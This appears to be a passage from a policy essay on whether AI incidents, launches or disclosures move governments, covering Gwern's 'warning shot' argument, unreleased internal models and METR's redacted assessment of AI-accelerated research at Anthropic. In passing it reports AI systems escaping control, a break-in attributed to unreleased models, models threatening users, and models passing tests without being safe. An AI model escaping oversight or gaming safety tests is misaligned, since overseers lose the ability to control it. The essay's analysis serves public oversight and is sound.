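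He therefore proposes that an independent tester examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block models that failed, much as aviation regulators ground aircraft.

Washington's change of course in April fits Amodei's account well, but the European duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 do not, because legislators passed both before AI had done anything comparable to Mythos. A reluctant government may need to see AI's effects before it acts quickly, while patient legislators who already have a draft law can pass it without seeing them.

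What outsiders can see also depends on what companies reveal. According to the dates Yudkowsky and colleagues give, OpenAI's agents were already loose on the internet when Amodei wrote that serious autonomy risks might not be far off. Outsiders could not react to the agents until the end of July.

OpenAI releases models step by step, a policy it calls iterative deployment and which Altman defended in the Senate. The policy is meant to let people see what AI can do without an accident having to reveal it. Unlike secrecy, it lets users find faults that testers missed, and a teacher or a bank can learn what a model does by using it. It works as a warning system only if the public models stay close to the best ones and people notice the total change across many small steps.

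The evidence for this is mixed. ChatGPT made politicians pay attention mainly because it was released for free, but the free release of GPT-5 persuaded some officials that progress was slowing. Mythos drew the fastest reaction of all even though almost no one could use it, which suggests that officials who trust the source of a warning don't need to try the product.

The AI researcher David Krueger argues that governments don't need a catastrophe before they act. He has watched concern about AI grow steadily for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people care about the danger but aren't paying attention or don't understand it, so statements and smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can be enough to prompt action. Job losses could also create pressure for limits on AI.

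Krueger's more original argument is that politicians have a personal stake in preventing an AI catastrophe. With most past dangers, they could wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives weren't at risk. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, possibly without a smaller disaster first, so once they believe this, they should treat it like a threat of war. He prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

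Events since the summer support the first part of this argument. Burnham and the *Qiushi* essay both addressed loss of control before any catastrophe. But the nuclear comparison is less comforting than Krueger intends. Governments that understood the bomb early responded by building it, and the postwar proposals for international control came after Hiroshima and failed. Similarly, DeepSeek R1's demonstration of powerful technology made officials in Washington want to win.

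One reader of Krueger's essay doubted that abstract reasoning moves people and suggested vivid fictional scenarios instead, arguing that a warning has to be visceral but doesn't have to be real. Biden's reaction to *Mission: Impossible* is a small precedent.

### Events that people read differently

Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023. Writing about the chatbot, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot does no serious harm, so anyone can take it as proof that the danger was overblown. People who promise to worry once there is a warning shot can therefore decide for themselves whether any event counts as one.

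Gwern adds that early signs of danger will look clumsy, even endearing, like a small child threatening to hit someone. Developers patch the fault, people joke about it, and the next example seems normal. He compares this with industrial accidents, where investigators usually find a series of near misses that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed.

In almost every episode since 2022, people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same event. Treasury officials saw Mythos as a threat to the banks, while curl's lead developer saw mostly marketing. Moody describes the summer's escapes in detail but still rejects the word "rogue" as misleading. Microsoft treated the Bing chatbot's behaviour as a fault to correct, while newspapers treated it as a cause for alarm.

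As Gwern shows, no event is bound to persuade, but some are harder to dismiss than others. The confirmed flaws that Mythos found were hard for officials to dismiss because a flaw in an operating system is real whatever anyone concludes about the future of AI.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, accepts that events can matter but thinks their effect is proportional to prior preparation. She imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients to reduce cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and some of those who accept the truth debate end-of-life care instead of AI. Elmore would prepare people by teaching them a general view of why AI is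 dangerous, since nobody can predict which scenario will occur.

She leads a campaign, so she has a stake in believing that campaigning is what counts. Still, the events of 2023 largely support her, because the people with prepared proposals had the most influence on what governments did. The Mythos episode complicates her argument, because Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell were ready to understand a threat to bank computers, but AI campaigners had done little to prepare them. Their readiness came from financial regulators' long experience of cyberattacks. Such experience helps only with dangers that resemble old ones, and no ministry has comparable experience of an AI that resists control.

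Frequent launches could also make people pay less attention to each one. Since early 2024, the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed about every seven weeks, so a legislator who spends a year on a bill will see it change roughly seven times before the vote. The improved DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.5 were received quietly, which could be an early sign of people growing numb to launches. It could also be that people had just caught up and had little to learn from the next model, as in the threshold example. If people were growing numb, their concern about AI itself would be falling, but American surveys show no such fall.

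### Models that never launch

All of these arguments depend on outsiders eventually seeing new models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that outsiders might stop seeing the best ones. More than two dozen sources told her about models inside Anthropic and OpenAI that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

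An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since it is responsible for training and for its own use of models. The summer's incidents support Anthropic's point. According to Mills, unreleased models caused the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule triggered by launches would not have covered it.

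Internal models matter most if companies use them to build better AI. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October to find out how far this had gone. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

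METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the limits of the evidence. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. It may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real work.

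In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step and that the pace had otherwise not changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. But including them raises the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, and both numbers lie within METR's interval, so the numerical case for a hidden acceleration is weaker than he suggests. METR had stronger evidence that it could not publish.

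In the threshold example, low visibility made people's revisions rarer and larger. The same would happen if companies kept their best models internal while AI sped up research, and more capability would build up unnoticed each month.

Powerful models are hard to keep secret, because their results attract attention and employees talk. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years, the news spread widely. The celebrity news site TMZ picked up Mills's story the same day, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), so a report about unreleased models reached an audience far outside technology. Companies also need revenue, and some insiders favor selling access for particular fields, such as science, while keeping the full model private.

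But a proof shows what a model can do in mathematics and reveals little about whether the model obeys its developers. Leaks depend on individual employees and reach the public when a reporter has enough sources. The June order doesn't fill the gap, because the government's 30 days run up to the date when a developer gives a model to trusted partners, and a model that stays inside the company has no such date.

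### Disclosure in place of a launch

METR's assessment is the best test so far of whether disclosure can prompt governments to act as launches have. AP (2026) carried the main finding the day it came out, and Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Within four weeks, Burnham warned Parliament about self-improving AI on the basis of briefings and company figures. His warning can't be credited to METR's report alone, but Britain's response shows that a head of government will react to information about models he has never used.

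METR could carry out the assessment only because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic controlled what outsiders could read. The company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the problem worse. Giving a regulator the full evidence would avoid much of that risk, but the public would again have to trust a classified judgement.

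Companies' own reports can also be accurate but misleading. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "about two" would have been more informative.

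The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support the report's conclusion. A threshold is much like the fire alarm that Katja Grace wanted people to build before there was smoke, but it is of limited use if the company that would have to stop work decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

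Some existing laws already cover what companies do internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see them. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would disclose far more. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the United States and China would agree to let everyone see nearly anything an AI researcher could see. Countries would then discuss what frightened them and perhaps ban it. In the plan's scenario, more "Mythos moments" create the demand for such a deal, so even this alternative to relying on launches would need something like them to get started.

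Even compulsory reports would be less vivid than a chatbot. An acceleration factor of 1.9 is an indicator in Kingdon's sense, and officials easily ignore indicators. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests one way to make such information harder to ignore. The American government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter proposes the same requirement for the worst AI risks. Finance ministries are used to working with estimated losses, and in April the warning about Mythos spread fastest among the institutions that protect banks.

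Cotra's September essay identifies a harder problem, which is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape control. Good scores on existing tests may only show that a company trained the model to pass them. A government can require developers to report computing power, incidents and the share of research that AI does, because these can be counted, but it can't yet require a reliable measurement of the danger that Burnham and the *Qiushi* essay described.
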